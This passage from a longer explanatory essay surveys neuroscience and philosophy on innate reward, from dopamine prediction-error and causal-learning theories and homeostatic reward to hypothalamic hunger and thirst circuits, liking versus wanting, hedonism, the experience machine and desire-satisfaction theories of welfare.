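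The animal still needs to predict the future, and it can do so with Bayes' rule:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose a sound came before every reward the animal has had, but occurs twice as often as the reward. Then p(cue | reward) is 1 and the ratio of reward frequency to cue frequency is 0.5, so the animal can conclude that half the sounds lead to a reward.

The two theories predict the same results for most of the classic experiments, so Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests for which the predictions differ. They measured dopamine in mice, in the nucleus accumbens core, where the evidence for prediction error was especially strong. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar solution at random times, on average every 12 seconds. A mouse can't expect its first drop, so the prediction error should be largest at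 first and then shrink a little as the mouse learns to expect sugar there. The dopamine response instead grew in every mouse.

The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, as expected if sugar is an innate reward, but their dopamine response started low. When an untrained animal receives an unexpected reward, the prediction error should equal the reward, so using the dopamine response to measure sugar's innate reward would have understated it.

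In another test, Jeong and colleagues lengthened the delay between a sound and the sugar from 3 seconds to 9. If value falls by a tenth for each second of waiting, the value of a sound that leads to a reward of 1 should drop from 0.73 to 0.39. The mice soon learned to lick later, but their dopamine response to the sound did not change significantly. In a third experiment, the mice got one cue, then a second cue, then the sugar. The researchers suppressed the dopamine neurons from the second cue until the sugar arrived. Under temporal-difference learning, the mice should have learned nothing, but all of them learned the task.

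Defenders of prediction error can reply that mice divide time into states differently than the standard model assumes. Jeong and colleagues admit that they can't rule out every such assumption, but argue that this flexibility currently makes prediction-error theory unfalsifiable. Their own theory doesn't explain innate reward either. It assumes that some stimuli are innately meaningful and that others become meaningful by causing them, so it also needs a list of the innate ones.

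### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Part of the disagreement may come from treating dopamine neurons as a single kind of cell. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) review evidence that dopamine neurons projecting to different parts of the brain differ in their genetic profiles and activity, and that many don't signal reward prediction error at all. This signal is clearest in neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens and nearby areas, but even these can respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, although the error in value should be close to 0.

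A burst of dopamine might not require a reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats that were learning that one neutral cue predicted another. Dopamine release followed errors in these predictions as well as errors in predicting reward. If this is right, a researcher can't identify an innate reward by looking for whatever triggers dopamine in an inexperienced animal, because an unexpected but worthless event might trigger it too.

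Other recent work supports the original account. *Dopamine and learning*, a commentary by Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), describes a new study as confirming that dopamine drives learning by generating a prediction error, and not just by making the reward seem more valuable. Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard has worked out how a circuit could calculate the error. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the team trained mice to associate a smell with direct stimulation of their dopamine fibres. Neurons in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, came to respond to the smell much as they do after training with water.

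When Uchida's team stimulated these striatal neurons, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and then went quiet. The delayed pause subtracts what has just happened from what is happening now, which approximates the temporal-difference calculation. Untrained mice showed the same pattern, so the circuit for calculating errors seems to be innate. That doesn't make any particular reward innate, since the mice learned from a laser, which is not on any proposed list of basic rewards.

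The causal account has gained evidence too. ANCCR implies that if rewards are ten times as far apart, the animal should learn ten times as much from each one, so it should learn as much from six pairings in an hour as from sixty. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports this kind of proportional scaling. The temporal-difference rule with a fixed learning rate predicts that the animal would learn more from sixty pairings.

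Sometimes both sides can explain the same result. Qian and colleagues found that an animal's response to a cue weakens more when extra rewards come without a cue than when a different cue precedes them. They took this as evidence that animals learn by predicting forwards, from cue to reward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as similar. If so, the cued extra rewards would still have had a familiar kind of cause, which would have preserved the original association.

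Dudhabhate and Costa think researchers will either improve the temporal-difference account considerably or abandon it. Uchida himself says prediction error is only part of how the brain learns from reward, and Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, says the new circuit evidence doesn't completely rule out his theory. The outcome of this debate would change our picture of learning, but it might not help much to list the basic rewards. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw, who admires Uchida's study, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value in the first place.

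### Where the organism ends and the environment begins

Singh, Lewis and Barto draw the boundary between agent and environment inside the animal, because an organism has to compute its own reward. Hunger then counts as part of the environment, one of the conditions the learning part of the animal has to deal with.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, notes that if a reward seems to depend on something inside the agent, a theorist can always treat that thing as part of the environment by adding it to the description of the state. The mathematics then works as before. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, find this reasonable for hunger but harder to accept for moods and moral attitudes. A hamburger is less attractive to someone nervous about an exam or to a committed vegetarian, but it seems odd to call a person's vegetarianism part of their environment.

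Suppose a hungry vegetarian values a hamburger at −2, and a hungry meat-eater values it at 5. We could say that the reward function takes vegetarianism as an input and gives −2, or that it gives everyone 5 for the meat and the vegetarian's learned values subtract 7. Both descriptions predict that the vegetarian will refuse the hamburger. To find the innate rewards, we would want to count everything learned as part of the agent rather than the reward function. But some learned things may help to produce the reward signal, as the predictors in Byrnes's theory do, and then we can't cleanly separate the two.

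In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada distinguishes reward objects, which are out in the world, from reward signals, which are in the head. In one example, a boy watches American football with his father and friends and grows attached to the Detroit Lions, and the team itself becomes a source of reward signals. Sripada treats the things that made the attachment possible, such as companionship and displays of athletic skill, as the innate part. If so, a list of basic rewards would have to include the process of attachment as well as the things that start it, and Sripada offers only a rough account of that process.

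### Reward as closing a gap

If organisms compute their own rewards, a theory should say how. The neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin made the best-known proposal in 2014, under the name homeostatic reinforcement learning. It revives Hull's idea of drive reduction in a form that a learning algorithm can use. The body has a set point for each thing it regulates, such as temperature or stored energy, and an event is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its set points:

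reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and the distance is the square of the gap between the current level and the set point. A portion of food that adds 2 units then produces the following rewards.

| Energy level | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 to 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 to 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same food is worth five times as much to a very hungry animal as to one that is nearly full, and it is unpleasant to an animal that has had enough. These values follow from the set point and the rule for measuring distance from it, so nobody has to specify them separately.

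The rule can also combine needs. Suppose an animal's energy and water levels are both 4, and each has a set point of 10. If distance is the sum of the two squared gaps, the animal starts at 36 + 36 = 72. Two units of food reduce this to 52, for a reward of 20. One unit of food and one of water reduce it to 50, for a reward of 22, so the animal should prefer the mixture. Juechems and Summerfield give an example with the same result.

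An animal would not gain reward overall by starving itself and then eating. Falling from 10 to 4 gives a reward of −36 and climbing back gives +36, so the total is zero without discounting. With γ at 0.9, the later reward counts for only 32.4, and the total is −3.6.

The theory still leaves the reward function ambiguous. Suppose that eating gives no reward, and that an animal instead receives a penalty of a tenth of its distance at every step. With γ at 0.9, staying at 4 forever brings a penalty of 3.6 a step, for a discounted total of 36, whereas moving to 6 and staying there brings a penalty of 1.6 a step, for a total of 16. The advantage of eating is 20, as before. The two reward functions differ only by potential-based shaping, so we can't tell from an animal's choices whether food is rewarding or hunger is punishing.

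The theory also has to explain why saccharin is rewarding, which Hull's theory couldn't. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a food will help the body, and gives the reward before the nutrients arrive. This explains why sweetness is rewarding, but Sheffield and Roby's rats kept working for saccharin although it gave them no nutrients. The brain must therefore be slow to correct the estimate, or unable to. If it is unable to, sweetness has an innate reward of its own, which the set point doesn't explain.

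Set points are even harder to find for the other things people want. A set point for company could explain why people get lonely and why they sometimes want to be left alone. It wouldn't explain friendship, because someone who has lost a friend isn't consoled by spending the same number of hours with a stranger. Knowledge fits even less well, since a person who has learned a lot about birds often wants to learn more. Either the set point keeps rising or there isn't one. The reward for learning progress described earlier doesn't need a set point, only a falling rate of error.

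Juechems and Summerfield propose that people learn new set points for things like financial stability and moral worth. This may describe adult goals well, but learned set points are not part of the innate reward function.

### Circuits for hunger, thirst and company

The best evidence about innate rewards comes from the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that regulates the body. Some of its neurons, called AgRP neurons after a substance they release, become more active when an animal is short of food. Aponte and colleagues (2011) made these neurons sensitive to light in mice and used light to switch them on. Well-fed mice began to eat voraciously within minutes, without any training, and the amount they ate depended on how many of the neurons the light activated.

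Betley and colleagues (2015) tested whether this activity acts as a reward or a punishment. Mice learned to avoid a flavour they had tasted while the neurons were artificially active. When the researchers silenced the neurons in hungry mice, the mice learned to prefer the flavour they tasted during the silencing. Both results support the idea that hunger is punishing, which choices alone could not have established, although food may also be rewarding.

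Thirst works in a similar way. Allen and colleagues (2017) identified neurons in the hypothalamus that become active when a mouse lacks water. Stimulating them with a laser made mice drink and press a lever for water, and the mice pressed faster as the frequency of stimulation increased. The mice also learned to press a lever that only paused the stimulation. Few experiments come closer to locating an innate punishment and controlling its strength. But laser frequency doesn't measure thirst on a scale shared with hunger, so we can't use this result to work out how much thirst is as bad as a given amount of hunger.

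Liu and colleagues (2025) found something similar for company. Mice that have been alone for some time interact more than usual when they meet other mice again, just as hungry mice eat more when they find food. They identified one group of neurons in the hypothalamus that is active during isolation and another that is active during reunion. Mice that could not touch others did not satisfy their need for company, so touch was necessary. Touch is a more precise trigger than "belonging" or "social contact", and the finding recalls Harlow's monkeys, which clung to cloth mothers.

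These circuits supply several parts of a finished specification: a trigger, a dependence on the state of the body, and behaviour that needs no training. But learning also affects them. Chen and colleagues (2015) found that the activity of AgRP neurons falls within seconds when a hungry mouse detects food, before it eats. The neurons therefore respond to what the mouse expects as well as to what its body lacks, and mice can learn which sights and smells predict food.

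*Drives, Values, and Goals as Domain Translations of Behavioral Control* (2026) argues that bodily drives run through concentrated circuits, whereas goals depend on networks spread across the front of the brain. This may explain why researchers have located hunger in the brain before friendship. The argument is theoretical and has not been peer reviewed. If it is correct, the method that worked for thirst will work for only some of the basic rewards.

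### From mice to people

Humans have AgRP neurons too, and there is some genetic evidence that the pathway does a similar job. The neurons are named after AgRP, a substance they release that blocks a receptor called MC4R. People with mutations that disable this receptor are often intensely hungry from early childhood and gain a great deal of weight. This makes hunger the strongest human case, but it shows only that the pathway controls appetite, not that people learn from its activity as a punishment.

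The human evidence about company is less direct. Tomova and colleagues (2020) had 40 adults spend ten hours alone on one day and ten hours without food on another. Afterwards, a midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons responded more to pictures of people socializing when the participants had been isolated, and more to pictures of food when they had been fasting. The result suggests that people crave company after ten hours without it. But the participants were adults who had learned what the pictures meant, so the result doesn't show that the craving is innate.

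Researchers have also measured dopamine directly in people, during brain surgery for Parkinson's disease. Kishida and colleagues (2016) found that the signal during an investment task combined errors about the reward a person received with errors about what another choice would have brought. Dopamine in people may reflect the same kind of calculation as in monkeys given juice, but with inputs, such as regret over an investment, that no one has traced back to anything innate.

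The laser experiments have no equivalent in healthy people. The result about touch may not fully apply to people, since a phone call can relieve loneliness without touch. Perhaps the caller's voice is an innate trigger, or people have learned to associate it with being together.

### Several learning systems

So far the reward has been a single number, which can be a poor guide for learning. Schultz and colleagues warned that an animal that knew only that things had gone better than expected, and not why, might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, several groups now propose that different dopamine neurons serve several value functions at once.

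Keeping separate values for food and water lets a rat adjust as soon as its needs change. Suppose one lever delivers food and another delivers water, and each has a value of 1 for what it delivers. When the rat chooses, it multiplies each value by its current need. If its hunger is 3 and its thirst is 1, the levers are worth 3 and 1, so it presses for food. If its hunger then falls to 0, it switches to water at once. A rat that had stored only the totals, 3 and 1, would have to press both levers again to find out that the totals had changed.

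A rat like this learns from two reward functions, one for food and one for water. A theorist could still combine them into one by including the rule that weighs food against water. This is harder if the systems learn about different things and no fixed rule combines them. Puffs of air and drops of salty water did not produce the usual burst in the dopamine neurons Schultz recorded, so innate punishments may well depend partly on another system. A news summary on The Transmitter's *Reward system* page describes mice that seek information out of curiosity and whose brains represent this desire separately from the desire for a tangible reward.

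But a brain could learn in several ways from a single reward function. It might store the value of some cues and infer the value of others, while drawing on the same rewards for both. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found evidence of such sharing in rats. The same dopamine neurons responded to cues that the rats had experienced with a reward and to cues whose value they could only have inferred.

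One function can describe both systems if the exchange rates are stable, so that a sip of juice always makes up for the same puff of air. If the rates depend on which system is in control, Butlin's suspicion is correct and a person has no unique reward function. A finished specification would then need a separate list for each system and a rule for which system is in control.

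## Hedonism: pleasure as the only basic reward

If a sip of juice can make up for a puff of air, the brain must have some way of comparing the two. Hedonists think it uses pleasure and pain. In their view, pleasure is the only basic reward, and pain is its negative counterpart. They think people want everything else, from food to friendship, only because it pleases them or spares them pain.

People use the word "hedonism" both for claims about motives and for claims about value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Psychological hedonism holds that people ultimately seek only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Welfare hedonism holds that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only pain is bad. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, seems to have believed both.

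Neither claim entails the other. Someone might seek only pleasure and miss out on something else that would have been good for them, such as knowledge. And a father who sits up all night with a sick baby may want only that the baby gets well, even if only pleasure is good for the father. In that case, he has made himself worse off for the baby's sake. A hedonist could get from the first claim to the second by adding that whatever a person ultimately wants is good for them, but that is a separate theory of welfare that needs its own defence.

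### The argument from a common scale

Peter Carruthers (2024), in a summary of *Human Motives*, describes a "new hedonism" that draws on the science of emotion. He thinks it is powerful, and he wrote the book to refute it. The argument goes like this:

1. People often have to choose between things with nothing obvious in common, such as honey and the stings they would suffer to get it.
2. To compare such things they need a common scale, and pleasure and displeasure provide it.
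3. People therefore choose whichever option has the best balance of pleasure over displeasure.
4. Pleasure and displeasure are features of a person's own experience.
5. So whatever people choose, they are ultimately after pleasant experiences for themselves.

Suppose the thought of the honey has a pleasantness of 6 and the thought of the stings has a pleasantness of −4. The total is 2, so raiding the hive is worth it. If the bees are angrier and the thought of the stings falls to −8, the total is −2 and the raid is no longer worth it.

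There is good evidence for the first three steps. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) reviews research suggesting that when people decide without explicit reasoning, they imagine each option, respond to it with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and generally pick the one that pleases them most or displeases them least. A draft paper, *Liking versus Wanting*, adds that a single network of brain areas seems to produce the pleasantness or unpleasantness of pains, moods, emotions and felt desires. Largely separate parts of the brain process pleasantness and unpleasantness, but the brain can compare their results. If so, the fact that puffs of air didn't excite Schultz's dopamine neurons doesn't show that people have two reward functions.

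Carruthers accepts all this but rejects the fourth step. He holds that pleasure is a way of perceiving something as good. The pleasure of eating a ripe strawberry presents the strawberry as good, much as vision presents it as red. When someone is pleased by the thought of saving a life, the pleasure consists in the rescue seeming worth doing. They act because it seems worth doing, not because they predict a warm feeling afterwards.

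The option a person most likes the thought of is easy to confuse with the one they expect to enjoy most. A woman who leaves money to her grandchildren may like the thought of them at university, although she knows she won't be alive to enjoy it. The research on decisions supports only the claim that people choose what they like the thought of.

Carruthers relies on his theory of pleasure to avoid hedonism, but other philosophers dispute that theory. An older theory treats pleasure as a quality of experience that is good in itself. If that theory is right, hedonism follows, according to the bookseller Akademika's description of *Human Motives* (2023). In *Beyond good and bad*, Barlassina defends another rival theory, in which an unpleasant experience contains a command, roughly "less of me!", and a pleasant one contains "more of me!". Carruthers argues that this theory would also lead to hedonism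 if pleasure and displeasure lie behind every decision, because each command is about one's own experience.

Carruthers's main argument against the rival theories is that pleasure carries information about what helps an organism survive and reproduce, which explains why brains use it for learning and choosing. But he allows that a pleasure might carry both this information and a command. He also notes that snails can learn what is good for them, so the command theory requires them to represent their own experiences, though he concedes that they might do this without any concept of a mind. He has therefore shown that the science doesn't require hedonism, but not that hedonism is false.

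### A parent and a soldier

Suppose a mother gives one of her kidneys to her son. A hedonist can say that she expects to be happy when he recovers, or that she wants to avoid the guilt of refusing. Hedonism would also have fitted a refusal, since the hedonist could then have said that her fear of the operation was stronger.

A better test would separate her son's health from her own feelings, for example by having doctors offer her a pill that would make her forget he was ever ill and leave her perfectly content. If she cared only about her own feelings, she should take the pill and keep the kidney. Most parents would surely refuse. The hedonist can reply that she would refuse because the thought of taking the pill horrifies her. It probably does, but she is horrified that her son would go untreated, and the pill would end the horror within minutes, so someone who cared only about her own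 feelings would have little reason to refuse it.

A soldier who falls on a grenade to save his friends is a harder case for the hedonist, because he won't live to feel anything. He may expect a reward in heaven, or act from training before he has time to think. Otherwise the hedonist has to say that the soldier prefers death to the guilt he would feel if he survived. The soldier would then have to conclude, in about three seconds, that the rest of his life would contain more pain than pleasure. Some soldiers may believe this, but it is implausible that all of them do. On Carruthers's account, the soldier's act can be explained simply by saving his friends seeming worth doing to him.

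### Butler's objection and an evolutionary one

The English clergyman Joseph Butler made the classic objection to hedonism in sermons published in 1726. People want particular things, such as food or a friend's recovery, and feel pleasure when they get them. A football fan enjoys a win because she wanted her team to win, and someone who didn't care about the result would get no pleasure from it. Butler concluded that pleasure is usually a by-product of desires for other things.

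The philosopher Elliott Sober has replied that this does not refute hedonism. The fan's pleasure may depend on her wanting the team to win, but she may want that only because she wants pleasure. Butler's order, in which desire comes before pleasure, also fails for some simple pleasures, since a newborn can enjoy its first taste of sugar without having wanted anything sweet.

Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson proposed a different objection in 1998. Justin Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, sets it out as a comparison between two ways in which natural selection could have got parents to look after their children. It could have given parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. Or it could have given them an ultimate desire for pleasure, made childcare pleasant, and relied on them to notice the connection. Sober and Wilson compare the two designs in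 three respects:

- Both were equally available to evolution, because both need only beliefs and desires.
- Both use about the same amount of energy, because a thought about someone else's pleasure costs no more than a thought about one's own.
- The altruistic design is more reliable, because a hedonistic parent who stopped believing that childcare was pleasant would stop doing it.

Suppose each part of a parent's motivation works properly 99% of the time. An altruistic parent needs only one part, the desire for the child's welfare, and so is reliable 99% of the time. A hedonistic parent needs both the desire for pleasure and the belief that childcare brings it, and so is reliable about 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99).

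The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that natural selection doesn't always find the best design. He also suggested that the belief might be so firmly built in that no evidence could change it, which would make the hedonistic parent just as dependable. Garson answers that a mutation could still stop the belief from developing, and that even a small disadvantage matters over many generations.

Garson is right about reliability, but the claim about availability is doubtful. If our ancestors already sought pleasure, starting to enjoy their young might have been a smaller step than acquiring a new kind of ultimate desire. Nobody knows which was easier. Garson treats the argument as strong evidence that could be outweighed, but it seems weaker than that.

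### Pleasure as a teacher

Garson agrees with traditional hedonists that pleasure governs people's aims, but he thinks people can ultimately want anything, including someone else's welfare. His view, reinforcement hedonism, is that an ultimate desire lasts only if it has some association with pleasure. He calls the traditional view inferential hedonism, because it has people infer what to want from beliefs about what will please them. Reinforcement hedonism is the form of hedonism closest to a claim about the reward function, since it concerns what people learn from.

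Garson compares a person's desires to a population under natural selection, in which pleasure determines which desires survive. The pleasure can come from imagining the desired thing, even if the person never gets it. A monk may want sex all his life without ever having it, and Garson thinks the desire persists because the monk enjoys imagining sex. Someone can also enjoy imagining revenge while knowing that taking it would be miserable.

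This version explains the soldier's last act better, because he doesn't have to expect any pleasure from it. His concern for his friends may have brought him pleasure hundreds of times, over meals and on leave, and so become strong enough that he acts on it even when doing so will kill him.

Garson cites as evidence an experiment by the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson, who let a rat drink sugar water and made it nauseous some hours later. The rat kept seeking sugar water as before, and lost interest only after it tasted the water again and immediately felt sick. Dickinson concludes that animals have one system that reacts automatically to the body's needs and another that pursues goals, and that pleasure and pain keep the goals in line with the needs. The experiment shows an unpleasant experience changing a goal without being part of it. But an inferential hedonist could say that the rat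 wanted a pleasant drink and learned that this one wasn't. Garson agrees that the experiment can't decide between the two views, and he relies on Sober and Wilson to decide between them.

Reinforcement hedonism is weakest in its claim that only pleasure strengthens desires. Pleasure plainly strengthens some desires, but something else might strengthen others, and Garson admits that he has no argument against this. He also says that finding a brain process that caused both the pleasure and the strengthening of the desire would undermine his view, because the pleasure itself would then not be what strengthened the desire.

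### Liking and wanting

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have spent decades separating the pleasure of a reward, which they call "liking", from the motivation to get it, which they call "wanting". The two usually occur together. They measure liking by watching faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape at something bitter, and human babies react in much the same way.

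In their best-known experiments, they used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the rats' striatum, up to 99% in some animals. The rats would have starved beside a full dish, so the researchers fed them through a tube. Yet when sugar solution reached their tongues, they licked their lips as much as healthy rats did. They also learned to dislike a sweet taste that was followed by illness. So losing dopamine removes the motivation to go and get food but not the pleasure of sweetness.

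Experimenters have also increased liking and wanting separately. According to *Liking versus Wanting*, stimulating one small area of the striatum makes an animal enjoy its food more, judging by its face, without making it eat more. Stimulating another area makes the animal eat more vigorously and work harder for food, but doesn't change its expression.

An animal can even want something it has never enjoyed. In 2013 Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, squirted unpleasantly salty water into rats' mouths whenever a certain lever appeared, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies need salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, though they had only ever found the salty water disgusting.

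The human evidence is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Some addicts go to great lengths to get a drug they no longer enjoy, and some patients with Parkinson's disease compulsively take more of a dopamine-raising medicine that gives them little pleasure. In older experiments, patients could press a button that sent a current to places near the striatum. They pressed it almost continually, but showed little enjoyment and mostly reported an urge to press again. *Liking versus Wanting* gives a milder, first-hand example of starting another game of solitaire while already bored with it.

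That paper holds that an addict may see nothing good in taking the drug except relief from the urge. Garson is more cautious, and reports Berridge as saying that there is no well-documented case of a person strongly wanting something while expecting no pleasure from it. A traditional hedonist can also explain the wish for relief. So the human cases show that people can want something far more than the pleasure can explain, but they don't prove that people can want something they expect no pleasure from.

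### Is either of them reward?

Wanting moves an animal to act at a given moment, so it resembles value more than reward. The starving rats lacked wanting but could still learn from a bad experience with sugar.

Liking is a better candidate because it occurs when the food arrives, and hunger makes food taste better. But animals also learn from things they can't taste. Sclafani's rats came to prefer a flavour because carbohydrate reached their stomachs through a tube, and the patients learned to press a button they hardly enjoyed pressing. If pleasure means conscious enjoyment, it probably isn't the only thing that drives learning.

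Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, would count the gut's signals as pleasure too, since he thinks pleasure can be unconscious. This keeps the claim that all evaluative learning depends on pleasure, but if any signal an animal learns from counts as pleasure, the claim is true by definition. Garson considers this worry and answers that reinforcement hedonism could turn out to be false, because a drug might strengthen a desire through dopamine without any pleasure. Discovering such a case would require a way to detect pleasure that doesn't rely on learning. The best one available is the rats' faces, but rats go on making the same faces after surgeons have disconnected the brainstem from everything above it, so the faces may be reflexes and weak evidence of what a rat feels.

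Butlin leaves open whether pleasure is reward itself, a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among several. The experiments on the gut favour the last option, if "pleasure" is used in its ordinary sense. If so, a complete list of what people innately enjoy would leave out some innate rewards.

### Pleasure as the only good

Welfare hedonism could be true regardless of what people learn from. Bentham proposed measuring each pleasure by factors such as its intensity and duration. By this measure, an hour at the theatre with an intensity of 5 would add 5 to a person's welfare, and a three-hour walk with an intensity of 2 would add 6, so the walk would be slightly better. John Stuart Mill agreed that only pleasure is good in itself, but objected that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, whatever their amount.

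Later defenders often start from pain. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic value*, argues that a person in severe pain has direct evidence that the experience is bad in some way, and that similar reasoning makes all pleasures good in some way. This argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that nothing else is good. To support that further claim, hedonists sometimes appeal to simplicity. *Value theory* (2014) also calls hedonism the simplest theory of value, but says there is no reason why the facts about value should be simple.

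An old objection is that pleasures have no feeling in common. Emotion Researcher's *Valence* illustrates it by contrasting the pleasure of smelling flowers with that of an orgasm. The objection matters for the list of basic rewards as well as for welfare, because if pleasures have nothing in common, "pleasure" is only a label for many different rewards, as Dunlap thought "flight" was a label for many different movements.

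Some philosophers reply that pleasures do share a common feeling, but that it is easy to miss. Carruthers points instead to the common brain network, and to the fact that people can trade one pleasure off against another. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, argues that a sensation is a pleasure because the person who has it wants it to be occurring. The smell of flowers and an orgasm can then both be pleasures without feeling alike. Carruthers objects that a person can enjoy finishing a tedious job without wanting that moment to go on. Heathwood could perhaps reply that the person wants the feeling while it lasts, without caring whether it continues. But if sensations are pleasures because people want them, welfare hedonism is no longer very different from the theory that people are better off when they get what they want.

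### The experience machine

The most famous objection to welfare hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they chose in advance. Someone inside would float in a tank with electrodes in their brain, convinced that they were making friends or writing a great novel. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and not just to have the experience of doing them.

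If life in the machine would be at least as pleasant as real life but worse for the person living it, something besides pleasure must matter to welfare. People's refusal to plug in also counts against psychological hedonism, since people who sought only pleasure should be glad to do it.

Hedonists reply that the refusal may come from status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been placed by mistake in a machine, had lived their whole lives there, and could now stay or leave. Their answers depended on what he told them about their real lives.

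| What students learned about their real life | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. If they mainly cared about contact with reality, far more of them would probably have left, especially for Monaco.

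This weakens Nozick's argument but gives hedonism little direct support. The students who stayed were keeping their friends and families, or what they had taken for them, so they may have stayed for reasons other than pleasure. And about half of those who knew nothing about their real life chose to leave for it. Status quo bias can't explain that, because it would have favored staying. Some may have been curious, but some presumably thought being in touch with reality was worth a risk.

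Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84% of his respondents rejected Nozick's original machine. He then devised a version meant to remove the bias, in which a stranger had already been moving back and forth between a machine and real life and now had to settle in one. Opinion was almost evenly divided. The large majority against the machine therefore seems to owe a good deal to how Nozick told the story. But life in the machine was supposed to be more pleasant, so a hedonist still has to explain why so many people think the stranger would do better without it.

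One explanation is that people have learned to care about reality. False beliefs usually end in disappointment, so a person might come to dislike being deceived for its own sake, as Parkinson's rats came to like a cue for its own sake. The dislike would persist even when the deception could do no harm. This may be true, but a similar story could explain away almost any value, including the value people place on pleasures they had to learn to enjoy.

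### What pleases people innately

Even if hedonists are right that pleasure is the only basic reward, a newborn must find some things pleasant and others not before it has learned anything. We would still have to specify which things these are, how pleasant each one is, and how the pleasure changes as the baby gets hungry or tired. Hedonism supplies a common scale, which is part of the rule for combining rewards, but it doesn't make the other requirements of a finished specification any easier to meet.

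Carruthers's theory of pleasure doesn't remove the difficulty. He holds that pleasures represent what is good for survival and reproduction, but we can't work out from evolutionary theory which events are pleasant, any more than we could work out which ones the brain rewards. Some of the responses he describes, such as fear of a suddenly looming object, seem to be built in, while others depend on experience. To predict whether a baby will learn to seek out voices, a hedonist has to find out whether voices please newborns, which would take much the same experiment as Vouloumanos and colleagues ran with speech and monkey calls.

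## Preference satisfaction and objective lists

Many people would turn down the experience machine because they want real friends and real achievements, and the machine would only make them believe they had them. Philosophers have two main explanations of why that could be a good reason. According to preference satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. According to objective list theory, several things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Some philosophers define desire in terms of reward, and the objective lists look rather like psychologists' lists of basic motives, so one might hope that a theory of welfare would reveal what people innately find rewarding.

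### Which desires count

Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* gives the simplest version of preference satisfaction theory, on which it is good in itself for people to get what they want and bad in itself for them not to get it. Most supporters add that stronger desires count for more. Suppose a woman's desire to publish a novel has a strength of 8 and her desire for free weekends has a strength of 3. If she publishes the novel but loses her weekends, she is better off by 8 − 3 = 5. A hoax letter accepting the novel might make her feel satisfied, but it would not fulfill her desire, because she would not have published the novel.

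The theory appeals partly because it ties each person's good to what that person cares about. Heathwood explains in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* that people can still be wrong about their own welfare, because they can be wrong about what will get them what they want. But if someone doesn't care about chess and never would, it is hard to see how playing it could be good for them in itself.

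The actual form of the theory counts the desires people really have, but it still needs a rule about timing. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. If the son no longer wants the ride at fifty, taking it would do him no good. Heathwood concludes that people benefit from getting something only if they still want it when they get it.

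The idealised form of preference satisfaction theory counts the desires that people would have if they knew the relevant facts, imagined each option vividly and reasoned well. David Sobel has argued that nobody could compare all the lives open to them from the inside, because living one of them can make a person unable to appreciate another. Connie Rosati has argued that knowing that much might change someone so much that their wishes would have no authority over the original person. Murphy (1999) points out that such arguments would refute the theory only if it needs the idealised form. A defender can return to actual desires, but must then deal with the desires that led philosophers to idealise.

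### Desires that seem to do people no good

Misinformed desires are the most familiar problem. A thirsty hiker wants to drink from a stream, unaware that the water will make her ill. On the idealised form, drinking does not benefit her, because she wouldn't want the water if she knew what was in it. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood defends the actual form, arguing that each supposedly defective kind of desire either isn't defective or is defective in a way that the theory allows for. The hiker's desire seems to be of the second kind. Drinking is good for her in itself, but if her desire for water has a strength of 5 and a week of illness frustrates other desires with a total strength of 40, it leaves her worse off overall by 35.

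This answer doesn't cover misinformed desires that cause no trouble later. Suppose a man wants to hurt Joe because he wrongly believes that Joe insulted him, and nobody ever finds out the truth. *Desires based on false beliefs* (2010) argues that cases like this give no reason to idealise. Ordinarily, such a desire is conditional: the man wants to hurt Joe only if Joe insulted him. Hurting an innocent Joe therefore doesn't give him what he wants. A man who wanted to hurt Joe regardless would be much stranger, but his desire wouldn't depend on a false belief in the same way.

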